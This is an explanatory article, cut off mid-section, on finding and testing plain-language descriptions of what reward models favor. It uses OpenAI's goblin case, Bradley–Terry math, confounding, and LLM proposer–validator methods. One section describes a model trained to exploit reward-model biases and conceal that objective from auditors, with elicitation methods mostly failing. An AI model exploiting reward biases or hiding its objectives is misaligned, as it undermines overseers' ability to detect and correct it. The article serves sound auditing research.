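# Finding and testing plain-language descriptions of what a reward model favors

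## What a reward model rewards, and why it has to be discovered

A reward model is a program, usually built from a language model, that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a score. AI developers use these scores to train another language model, making it more likely to write the kinds of response that score well. Each score is a single number without an explanation, so developers can train on it without knowing which features of a text raise it. Researchers can find those features and describe them in plain words by having a separate language model read high-scoring and low-scoring texts and propose differences between them. They then use statistical tests to check which proposals hold up.

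### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) documents a reward that favored something nobody had suspected. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found the increases especially alarming.

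The habit became hard to miss with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, Hacker News user pants2 counted three goblins in four messages. OpenAI looked again and found that goblin mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could choose and that came with standing instructions to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. PC Gamer reported that goblin mentions under Nerdy had grown by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

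Instructions to be playful might explain some of that, but they could not easily explain why the habit grew from one release to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out responses and learns from their rewards. With help from Codex, its coding agent, the company compared outputs from this stage that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

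A reward with no bias either way would do so in about half of them. OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the differences, which makes the figure hard to interpret. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favor, and a fair coin comes up heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation even with only 21 datasets, though it is somewhat more plausible if OpenAI examined many reward signals and picked the one that stood out.

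Users complained about the habit, a researcher named the words, and employees kept reporting examples. Software then compared many outputs, but only for words that someone had already picked. A word therefore gets tested only after it has annoyed someone, and by then training has continued. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it had the same affinity for goblins. A later search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the original check had not covered. If software could propose the words as well as test them, a developer could look for such habits in the reward before any user met them in the product.

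### From preference pairs to a single score

OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal" and does not explain how it computed the Nerdy one. The most common way to reward qualities that no formula captures, such as helpfulness or charm, is to learn the reward from human comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues used this method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People compare several responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Each comparison produces a preference pair: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The developers then remove a language model's last layer, which normally picks the next word, and train the rest to output one number for any prompt and response.

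The training rests on a statistical model of choice called Bradley–Terry. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward, turns this into

$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

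Suppose one response has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1. Their strengths are $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards. A reward of 2 therefore has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula.

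A preference pair records which response was chosen, but not why. If people tended to choose the more accurate answers, and those were also longer, a reward model can fit the data by scoring accuracy, length or some mixture of the two. The labels are also flawed, because annotators work under time pressure and disagree with one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The reward model combines the regularities in thousands of such choices, wanted and unwanted, into a single score.

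The number then trains another language model, which the literature calls the policy. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy $\pi^*$ has a simple form in terms of the starting policy $\pi_0$:

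$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This shows how training can turn a slight preference into a frequent behavior. Suppose that mentioning a goblin adds 0.5 to the reward and that responses with and without goblins are otherwise alike. Under Bradley–Terry, the response with the goblin is preferred only 62% of the time. But optimization multiplies the odds of a goblin by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is about 148 for $\beta = 0.1$. If 1% of responses mentioned goblins before training, about 60% would at the optimum. These numbers are only illustrative, and real training runs stop well short of the optimum, but small preferences in a reward model are worth finding because their effect on the odds is exponential.

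In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues measured the overall loss in quality from optimizing too far against a reward model. They trained policies against one reward model and used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for true quality. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and later fell, even though the policy was still being optimized for the first model's score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes their result as the gold score growing at first roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declining past some point. The KL penalty slows this process but doesn't show a developer which features of the text the policy has been exploiting.

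A habit rewarded in one context can also spread to others. OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to responses written under the Nerdy instructions, yet goblin mentions in samples without those instructions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI then used model outputs containing goblin mentions as examples in later training, which made the habit even more common.

### Association and effect

Finding out what a reward model favors means finding which attributes distinguish its high-reward texts from its low-reward texts, and which of those attributes raise the score when added to a text. An attribute here is a property, stated in plain words, that a single text either has or lacks, such as "ends with an offer of more help".

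The question about separation concerns an association. To answer it, one takes the average reward of texts with the attribute and subtracts the average reward of comparable texts without it. This difference is the reward gap:

$$\text{gap} = E[R \mid A = 1] - E[R \mid A = 0],$$

where $R$ is the reward and $A$ is 1 for texts that have the attribute and 0 for the others. The question about response concerns an effect. It calls for two versions of the same response to a prompt $x$, one with the attribute ($y_1$) and one without it ($y_0$), identical in every other way:

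$$\text{effect} = E[R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)].$$

The two quantities can be completely different. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to a complete answer and 1 point to an incomplete one, and half of 80 responses end with an offer of more help. The offer has no effect on the score in one case and adds a point in the other.

| | 40 responses with the offer | 40 responses without it | Reward gap | Effect of the offer |
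|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer ignored | 30 complete, 10 incomplete; average 2.5 | 10 complete, 30 incomplete; average 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Offer earns 1 point | 10 complete, 30 incomplete; average 2.5 | 30 complete, 10 incomplete; average 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |

Where a polite closing offer has no effect on the reward, responses that include one still score higher on average because they also tend to be more thorough. Where the reward model does favor the offer, it appears mostly in poor answers, whose lower scores cancel out the gain. Someone comparing only average scores would therefore report a preference in the first case, where there is none, and miss the real one in the second.

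In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a confounded dataset by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model they tested penalizes typos, but there is no evident reason for its scores to depend on a review's first letter. One review full of typos scored −7.6, and −5.6 after a language model rewrote it and fixed the spelling. When the researchers compared plain averages, starting with a vowel appeared to lower the score, and the apparent effect grew as they added more typos. An estimate that corrected for the typos stayed near zero. On ordinary datasets and several leading reward models, plain averages also gave much larger figures for length, complexity and helpfulness than their causal estimates did. They suspect that a good part of the much-discussed preference for long answers is an artifact of this kind of confounding.

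OpenAI's goblin comparison was more careful than a plain average because it compared outputs for the same task, but it still measured only an association. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have had to remove the goblin from a response, leave the rest unchanged and score it again, and it reports no such test. Its own sketch of the feedback loop starts with a playful style that earns reward and a verbal tic that appears in some of the rewarded examples.

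The distinction may hardly have mattered for the policy, because training makes whole responses more probable, including features the reward did not respond to. But it matters a good deal for repairing the reward. If the reward responds to the word, the repair is to stop rewarding that word. If it responds to whimsy in general, other creatures could replace the goblins once they are suppressed, which would fit the raccoons and pigeons that turned up later.

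Even a capable reader cannot reliably tell what a reward model favors by reading the responses, either. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read pairs of responses and describe what the higher-scoring one did more of. They then edited each described behavior into the lower-scoring response and out of the higher-scoring one. Across three reward models, both edits moved the score in the predicted direction for only 35% to 38% of the descriptions. Clumsy edits rather than wrong descriptions may explain some of the failures, and newer models may well do better. Still, most of the descriptions looked plausible from the text but failed to account for the score when tested.

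### When a favored attribute is a bias

Reward models should favor some attributes, such as a correct explanation in an answer. A bias is an attribute that the reward model favors even though it doesn't make the response better, so calling an attribute a bias requires a standard from outside the reward model.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, made this measurable. They make pairs of responses that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one attribute. The attribute counts as a bias if the version with it gets a higher reward on average but a judge prefers that version less than half the time. Their judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human opinion. In an automated audit of the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, ending an answer to a programming question with "Hope this helps!" reliably raised the score. The judge's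 dislike of the phrase was not statistically significant, however, so the evidence does not establish a bias.

A longer answer is sometimes better, so Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, require only that length not change whether a reward model scores a right answer above a wrong one. For school math problems, they prepared a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and an incorrect one, and checked how often each of five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. Padding changed the result for all five. An older reward model was more accurate when the correct answer was long. Several newer ones were less accurate, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the preference for length, so that short wrong answers could beat long right ones. The same team also tested hedging. Between two wrong answers, the one that admits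 doubt is surely better, yet all five reward models favored the confident one.

The reversal on length shows the risk of relying on a list of suspected preferences. A developer who assumed that reward models favor long answers would have had the direction wrong for some of the best models available. A list also includes only what its compilers thought of. An earlier method, by Jiang and colleagues in 2024, tested 15 attributes written in advance, and probably nobody would have put "mentions goblins" on such a list before the autumn of 2025. The candidate attributes therefore have to come from the texts and their scores.

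### The procedure

An investigator first collects texts that the reward model has scored and separates the high-scoring ones from the low-scoring ones. A language model called the proposer reads some of these texts, the discovery data, and suggests attributes that seem more common in the high-scoring ones. A validator, which may be another language model or a simple program, then marks whether each text in a separate held-out set has each attribute, and the investigator computes the reward gaps. A proposer can easily suggest hundreds of attributes, and a few will pass any single test by luck, so the investigator corrects for chance to limit false positives. For each attribute that survives, a language model called the rewriter produces counterfactual rewrites, which are copies of a response with that attribute added or removed and the rest unchanged. The change in reward between the versions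 gives the attribute's effect. People then decide, with or without help from a judge model, whether the reward model is right to favor the attribute and, if not, what to change.

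## Assembling the high-reward and low-reward texts

A comparison can find only differences between the texts it includes. Before a proposer reads any of them, the investigator has to decide which responses to compare with which, what should write them, which prompts they should answer, and which to hold out for testing.

### Pairs or piles

The easiest design is to score a large batch of responses, separate the high scorers from the low scorers, and look for differences. This goes wrong when the batch mixes different kinds of prompt. Suppose an investigator scores 100 answers to recipe requests and 100 replies to casual chat, and within each type, responses with a list have the same average reward as responses without one.

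| | Average reward | Responses with a list | Responses without a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe prompts | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| Chat prompts | 1 | 20 | 80 |
| Average reward after pooling | | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The 100 responses with lists average (80 × 4 + 20 × 1) / 100 = 3.4, and the 100 without average (20 × 4 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.6. Pooling the two types of prompt therefore produces a reward gap of 1.8 points, even though lists make no difference to the reward within either type. A new sample with the same mix of prompts would show the same gap, so it would not reveal the mistake.

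Even the three-point gap between recipes and chat may be meaningless. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences in reward, so training on pairs that answer the same prompt does not determine how high answers to one prompt should score relative to answers to another. A second reward model could differ from the first only in giving every chat reply 6 more points. It would make the same prediction about every pair that answers a single prompt, but the pooled averages would become 4.6 with lists and 6.4 without, and lists would now appear to lower the reward.

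Some training methods also discard these offsets. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train a language model to play the board game Diplomacy. GRPO samples a group of attempts from the same starting conditions and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so any offset the whole group shares cancels out. Comparing responses to the same prompt therefore matches the comparisons that both the reward model and a policy trained with GRPO learn from.

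Wang and colleagues give a version of the reward gap that respects this:

$$\text{gap} = E_x\Big[E[R(x,y) \mid A(y)=1] - E[R(x,y) \mid A(y)=0]\Big].$$

The inner averages run over responses to a single prompt $x$, and the outer one runs over prompts. In the recipe example, the result is zero. They decided against using this measure in their audit because responses with a given attribute can be very rare. A prompt contributes only if it has at least one response with the attribute and one without. With 8 responses per prompt and an attribute that appears in 1% of responses, only about 8% of prompts qualify.

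Pooling can be the right choice when a developer wants to use reward scores to pick the best responses from a collection that spans many prompts, because a tendency to score recipes above chat would then affect which responses the developer picks. *Poolwise (2026)* studies this kind of selection and compares how reward scores and human ratings vary between and within prompts. Pooling can also be unavoidable, since a log of real conversations may hold only one response to each prompt.

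An investigator who has only such a log can still adjust for known differences between prompts. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) introduces two ways to do this for political and educational texts. A covariate is a recorded property, such as topic or date, that might account for a difference. One example in the paper is national parks, which look like a partisan subject in American political speech largely because public land is unevenly distributed across states.

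Their first method sorts the texts into groups by covariate, subtracts each group's average from both the outcome and each candidate feature, and gives texts from rare groups more weight. If the groups were recipes and chat, lists would no longer explain any of the difference in reward. They tested the method on two collections of US Congress bill summaries, with known differences in subject planted between them, and rated from 0 to 1 how well the recovered descriptions matched the planted ones. When the relevant topics were scarcest in one collection, ordinary feature selection scored 0.39 and the adjusted version scored 0.73.

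Subtracting averages does not help if the difference changes direction between groups, for example if lists raise the reward of recipes but lower that of chat. The second method lets each feature have a separate effect in each group. It scored 0.60 against 0.48 when the planted differences reversed over time, but did no better than ordinary selection in the first experiment, so an investigator needs some idea of which situation to expect. Showing a language model the covariate labels alongside the texts did not reliably help. Neither method identifies which covariates matter, so if nobody records whether a prompt asks for a recipe, the spurious preference for lists returns.

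Comparing responses to the same prompt controls for every property of the prompt, including those the investigator hasn't identified. It is the better default when the investigator can generate new responses.

### Where the responses come from

The easiest way to get new responses is to draw ordinary samples from several language models. Wang and colleagues used six open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, set the randomness high enough to encourage variety, and discarded responses that exceeded the length limit. With samples like these, a developer can examine a reward model before training any policy against it.

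Mixing responses from different models, though, confounds the features of a response with the model that wrote it. If the largest model gives the best answers and also tends to open with a compliment, compliments will seem to earn reward. Fein and colleagues found that reward models are biased toward the styles of particular models, so which model wrote an answer may affect its reward even when the answers are equally good. Comparing responses by the same model to the same prompt removes this problem, but those responses vary less.

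Ordinary samples also miss attributes that the sampled models rarely produce. Drawing more responses per prompt helps. With 64 responses instead of 8, an attribute that appears in 1% of responses turns up at least once for 47% of prompts. Investigators can then keep the highest-scoring response to each prompt (best-of-n sampling) to see what mild optimization would select.

A response's reward depends on all its qualities together, so a feature common among high-reward responses may not be one the reward model favors. *Alignment Tampering (2026)* gives an example with the keyword "AI". In a controlled test, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two responses with similar content to each of 1,000 prompts, one containing the keyword and one not. Four outside reward models gave the responses with the keyword lower scores on average. During best-of-n sampling, however, the same four models gave higher average rewards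 to responses that contained it, presumably because those responses were better in other ways. Someone who read only the winning responses would have concluded that all four models favored "AI", which the controlled pairs contradict.

A more aggressive option is to use the reward model itself to guide the search for responses it scores incorrectly, as *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself (2025)* does. This can find failures that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, but the texts it finds don't show how often a policy would generate similar ones.

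Outputs from actual training contain the habits that training has reinforced. OpenAI used such outputs for its goblin comparison. Yan and colleagues used 900 game records from 25 steps of a successful Diplomacy run and looked for features of the text that grew stronger or weaker as training went on. One was the sending of duplicate messages, which the reward formula encouraged by giving 0.02 points per message in some phases of the game. The model had also begun writing duplicate entries in its diary, which received no reward. A trend over training therefore shows what changed, which can include habits that spilled over from rewarded ones. Yan and colleagues could check which habits were rewarded because they had written the reward formula themselves. With a learned reward model, an investigator would have to score texts with and without the duplicates.

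Strong optimization can make a favored feature too common to distinguish high-scoring outputs from low-scoring ones. In the earlier goblin illustration, halving the KL penalty weight to 0.05 would raise the share of responses mentioning goblins at the optimum from about 60% to 99.6%. Nearly all outputs in both groups would then mention goblins, so a proposer comparing the groups would report some other difference.

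The investigator can fix this by comparing the trained policy's outputs with the same model's outputs from before this training, on the same prompts. Goblins would stand out, but so would every other change, whether or not it was rewarded. To check whether a change was rewarded, the investigator can go back to the earlier responses, where the attribute still varies, and see whether those that have it score higher than others to the same prompt. This takes many samples if only 1% of the earlier responses have the attribute.

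### A model trained to exploit biases

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built an extreme case. They fed a model invented documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five. Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three had its training data, found the invented documents and worked out the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies. After more than 70 researcher-hours, that team had not found the objective and had listed fewer than 15% of the behaviors.

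The successful teams received reinforcement learning data consisting of the top-scoring quarter of responses. They did not succeed by contrasting high-reward with low-reward texts, and could hardly have done so with this data. Such data shows which attributes are common among high-reward texts, but not whether those attributes are less common among lower-scoring ones.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and released it publicly. They tested automated methods that use only the model's outputs, rather than running a contest between human teams. These methods failed to reveal the objective after the model was trained to conceal it. A red-teaming program that questioned the model over several turns got almost no confessions, even when the program was given the secret objective.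 Two other techniques, which had the model write the user's side of a conversation or continue a text about an AI assistant, had worked on the original in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but essentially did not work on the replica.

The habits were still visible in the model's responses. When asked about photosynthesis, it gave an efficiency both as a percentage and as odds, then recommended documentaries. So the failure concerns the reason behind the habits, and a search for favored attributes can work without the policy explaining itself. The prompts must elicit the habits, though, since a habit of adding chocolate to recipes shows only when someone asks for a recipe. *AuditBench (2026)*, a later test on 56 models with implanted behaviors that they do not admit to, offers some support for this reading. Its automated investigator did best with tools that used other models to generate diverse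 prompts, and less well with tools for inspecting the target's internals.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

An existing preference dataset already contains pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human choice for each pair, but whoever built the dataset has already decided how the responses differ. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish measurable preferences, which are attributes that vary between the two responses in a pair, from expressed preferences, which are attributes that predict which response the annotator chose. If the two responses in every pair take the same side on secular and traditional values, the data can't show which side people prefer, no matter how many annotators there are.

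How responses are generated strongly affects how they differ, as two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, illustrate. Annotators for both received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 language models at a high randomness setting, while Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to write four candidates expressing diverse values. Movva and colleagues described the differences within pairs of responses using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a text's numerical representation as a few active features. PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. On abortion, for example, one might give substantive information while another declined to answer. Community Alignment's responses had a fairly uniform style but differed in substance, such as whether they recommended luxury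 or budget options.

The expressed preferences depend on what each dataset could measure. With length held constant, PRISM responses that declined to give an opinion on a controversial topic won 14 percentage points less often. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Three quarters of the annotators also described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so the penalty probably doesn't reflect hostility to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model might also penalize sustainability on prompts where it is relevant, which would have to be tested with different prompts.

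An investigator can apply the same analysis to a reward model by replacing the annotator's choice with the response the model scores higher. The measurable attributes stay the same, so human and reward-model preferences can be compared on identical texts. The datasets should stay separate because pooling them could cancel out opposing preferences. For example, flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, but lower it in HH-RLHF, an early collection of helpfulness and safety judgments.

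### Which prompts, and how many kinds

The same cancellation, or at least dilution, can happen within a single broad set of prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven formatting attributes on the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. Across 512 prompts from a broad mixture, the model favored only one of the seven, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favored lists. If such requests made up 5% of a broad set, and adding a list raised the reward by one point on them and had no effect on other prompts, the average effect would be 0.05 points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise.

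Narrow sets reveal local preferences like this one, but someone has to choose the topics. After finding it difficult to extract coherent topics from public chat logs, Wang and colleagues wrote 20 by hand, then had one language model invent situations for each topic and another write several prompts for each situation. They acknowledge that synthetic prompts may not resemble what users ask. A finding from one topic should keep the topic in its wording, because "favors lists in how-to guides" is a different hypothesis from "favors lists".

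### Cutting the scores

The investigator has to decide which responses count as high-reward and which as low-reward. They can split the responses by quantile, for example by keeping the top and bottom quarters and dropping the middle, which gives the proposer a sharp contrast. The quantiles must be computed separately for each prompt, because a single threshold for the whole batch would bring back the pooling error, and recipes would fill the high-reward group. Sheshadri and colleagues split within prompts when they built training pairs for their replica, matching the two highest-scoring of six responses to each prompt with the two lowest.

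Extreme groups can mislead in other ways. The bottom quarter may consist largely of broken or truncated answers, in which case the proposer will report that the reward model favors complete sentences. The proposer would also miss a preference for medium length if very short and very long answers both landed in the bottom quarter and the answers with middling rewards were left out.

Using the full score avoids discarding texts. Yan and colleagues similarly correlated each feature with the training step number across the run, rather than only comparing early and late batches. If scores follow a bell curve and an attribute is only weakly related to them, an investigator who reduces each score to "above or below the median" needs about 57% more texts for the same precision. A reasonable compromise is to show the proposer the extremes and keep the full scores for the tests.

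### Setting data aside

The investigator should set aside the held-out data before any person or model reads the responses, and should keep all responses to the same prompt together. Suppose one prompt asks about sourdough, and the four of its eight responses that mention feeding the starter score highest. If the investigator splits the responses at random, some of those four will probably land on each side. If a proposer then suggests "mentions feeding the starter", the held-out data will support it, even though the attribute is irrelevant to every other prompt. When all eight sourdough responses are on the proposer's side, the hypothesis can only be tested on prompts about something else.

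Different prompts can still be near-copies of each other. When a model has written several prompts for one situation, as in the audit by Wang and colleagues, it is safer to keep them all on the same side of the split. The same applies to successive turns of a conversation, and to each of Yan and colleagues' groups of 16 Diplomacy games, because the games in a group shared a random seed for the other players.

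An investigator can compromise the held-out responses without using them to propose attributes, for example by reading them and then dropping a troublesome topic or changing the rule for excluding truncated answers. Wang and colleagues used one set to generate and refine candidate attributes, a second to filter them, and a third that they did not look at until they had committed to a final list of 17.

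## Asking a language model to propose the differences

After setting aside the held-out texts, the investigator can give the remaining texts, called the discovery data, to a language model that acts as the proposer. Many of its suggestions will be wrong, because a difference that is obvious in ten or twenty texts may not appear in the next hundred. But checking a suggestion is much easier than thinking of one, so researchers let the proposer guess freely and use a second model to test the guesses.

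### The first propose-and-check system

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, set out this division of labor for any two collections of text. Their proposer was GPT-3, an early large language model. Its prompts could hold only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left room for five texts from each collection. Each prompt listed the ten texts and ended with an unfinished sentence for GPT-3 to complete: "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1".

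When two collections overlap, five random texts from each may show no difference. The team therefore trained a smaller model, RoBERTa-Large, to guess which collection a text came from, and ranked the texts by its confidence. They built ten prompts from the top 5%, ten from the top 20% and ten from the full collections. Two completions per prompt gave 60 proposals.

A typical completion was "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group. The validator, which the team called a verifier, compared only one text from each collection at a time, so it couldn't check a claim about a whole group. The team blocked GPT-3 from writing words like "group" and cut off each completion at the first comma or period.

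The validator was a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. For a proposal $s$ and two texts, it answered whether the first text fit $s$ better than the second. The team asked this about 400 random pairs, in both orders, and scored each proposal as

$$\text{score}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[V(s, x_1, x_0) - V(s, x_0, x_1) + 1\big],$$

where $x_1$ and $x_0$ come from the two collections and $V$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A validator that always answered "yes" would give every proposal 0.5, the same as chance. A proposal that separated the collections perfectly would score 1. The system returned the five best.

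Neither the proposer nor the validator had been built for its task, so the team trained both. They collected 302 descriptions, such as "loves school" and "supports universal healthcare", had GPT-3 write texts to fit each one, and paid people to remove the texts that didn't fit. The proposer learned to recover a description from five texts that fit it and five that did not. The validator learned to pick which of two texts better fit a description.

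They tested the system on 54 classification datasets whose categories already had human descriptions. They judged whether the best of the system's five descriptions matched a human one or came close, without knowing which version of the system had produced which output.

| System | Datasets with a matching or close description |
|---|---|
| Untrained 13-billion-parameter proposer, no validator | 4 of 54 (7%) |
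| Same proposer, with validator | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| Trained proposer, with validator | 33 of 54 (61%) |
| Trained 175-billion-parameter proposer, with validator | 41 of 54 (76%) |

Adding only the validator raised the success rate from 7% to 31%, so the untrained proposer was already producing good descriptions among many bad ones.

At least one description recorded as a failure was correct. Researchers had been using a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models could tell subjective from objective writing. The system described the "objective" half as "is a plot summary of a film". The raters marked this as unrelated to the human description, but the dataset's creators had taken those sentences from film plot summaries. This is the kind of discovery we want from a reward model audit.

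The system also found that spam messages in another dataset contained more hyperlinks. To test whether a spam filter trained on that dataset relied on links, the team gave it ten of their own work messages containing links. The filter marked all ten as spam, but none of them after the team removed the links.

### Telling the proposer the goal

Any two collections of text differ in many ways, most of them uninteresting. If someone compares high-scoring and low-scoring essays to learn about writing style, "achieves higher scores" is true but useless. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore added a statement of the user's goal to the prompt. Its system, D5, used a later version of GPT-3 that could read up to 25 texts from each collection. For a reward model, the goal might be to find how high-scoring responses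 differ from low-scoring ones in style and format, rather than in correctness.

D5's validator read one text at a time, so each proposal had to be true or false of a single text. The proposer often wrote comparisons anyway, such as "is more likely to include slang or colloquial terms", and no single text can be "more likely" to do something. D5 used a grammar tool to flag comparative words and had GPT-3 rewrite the offending proposals. "Sounds happier than those from Group B" became "sounds happy". The system could then measure a proposal $h$ by how much more often it held in one collection than in the other:

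$$V(h) = E_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - E_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)],$$

where $T(h,x)$ runs from 0 to 1 and gives the certainty that $h$ is true of text $x$. (This $V$ is a difference in frequency, unlike the yes-or-no $V$ of the earlier system.)

Some group-level claims remained after the rewriting. When comparing reviews of two airlines, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, this description can be true only of American Airlines reviews, so it would separate the collections even if both airlines' staff were equally rude. Deleting the airline's name fixes the problem.

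To measure accuracy, the team had language models write 300 pairs of small collections with known differences. In one pair, the first collection might be mostly about sports and entirely in English, and the second mostly about art and entirely in French. If the goal asked about topic, language was a decoy, and a more conspicuous difference than the right answer. With GPT-4 as proposer, the top proposal was equivalent to the right answer in these shares of problems:

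| | With validator | Without validator |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | 27% | 8% |
| No goal in the prompt | 15% | 5% |

These rates are low partly because the grading was strict. Counting similar answers too raised the best rate from 27% to 53%. GPT-4 did no better than the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo, which also reached 27%, so the goal and the validator mattered more here than which of the two models proposed the differences.

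The team also gathered 675 real problems without known answers, covering subjects from product reviews to political speeches. On a sample of 100, they rated 79% of proposals as directly relevant when the prompt stated the goal and 52% when it did not. Relevance is subjective, but the raters did not know which prompt had produced which proposal, and each of them gave higher scores to proposals from the prompt that stated the goal.

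### From text collections to responses and preferences

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two language models' answers to the same prompts, which are much closer to the texts in a reward model audit. GPT-4o read five prompts at a time, with both answers to each, and proposed scales such as tone, running from formal to friendly. Two other models then judged which answer in each pair ranked higher on each scale. The system dropped a scale if these judges agreed little more than chance would predict. Because the judges always saw both answers, a comparison like "friendlier" was valid here, although it would not have been in D5.

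VibeCheck also looked for differences that its first proposals had missed. It used the surviving scales to predict which model wrote which answer, collected the pairs it predicted wrongly, and asked GPT-4o for new differences in those pairs. In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, this raised prediction accuracy from 69% after one round to 80% after three. An investigator can use the same procedure on a reward model by comparing the higher- and lower-scoring responses to each prompt instead of two models' answers.

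Dunlap and colleagues warn that if one model is much more accurate than the other, the proposed differences may be mostly about accuracy, so for math problems they used only questions that both models had answered correctly. The same precaution makes sense with a reward model, since correctness is often the most obvious difference between a high-scoring answer and a low-scoring one.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts from human preferences and produces a list of principles that would reproduce them. This reverses Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles. A language model reads a pair of responses, sees which one a person chose, and suggests short rules that could explain the choice. The system merges similar rules, tests the remaining ones on many pairs and keeps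 those that most often pick the response the person chose. Skipping the testing lowered performance on all four datasets the researchers tried, and by more than removing any other step.

### Describing what earlier proposals leave unexplained

Proposals written independently tend to describe the same obvious difference. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) avoid this by fitting the descriptions together in one statistical model. For each description, a text gets a 1 if the description is true of it and a 0 if not, and the model predicts the text's category from a weighted sum of these values.

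To add a description, the method represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and finds the direction among embeddings that best captures what the existing descriptions miss. To put this direction into words, the method sorts the texts by how far they lie along it and asks a language model what kinds of text come late in the list. It keeps the answers that best match the ordering. It then repeatedly removes the least useful description and finds a replacement in the same way.

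The team tested this on news articles grouped by a hidden combination of topic, place and language. They scored how well the recovered descriptions matched the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. Simply prompting a language model for descriptions scored 0.51, and the full method scored 0.73. On a task of sorting texts into topics, prompting scored 0.27 and the full method scored 0.64.

An investigator could adapt this to a reward model by predicting each response's reward, relative to the average for its prompt, from attributes already found:

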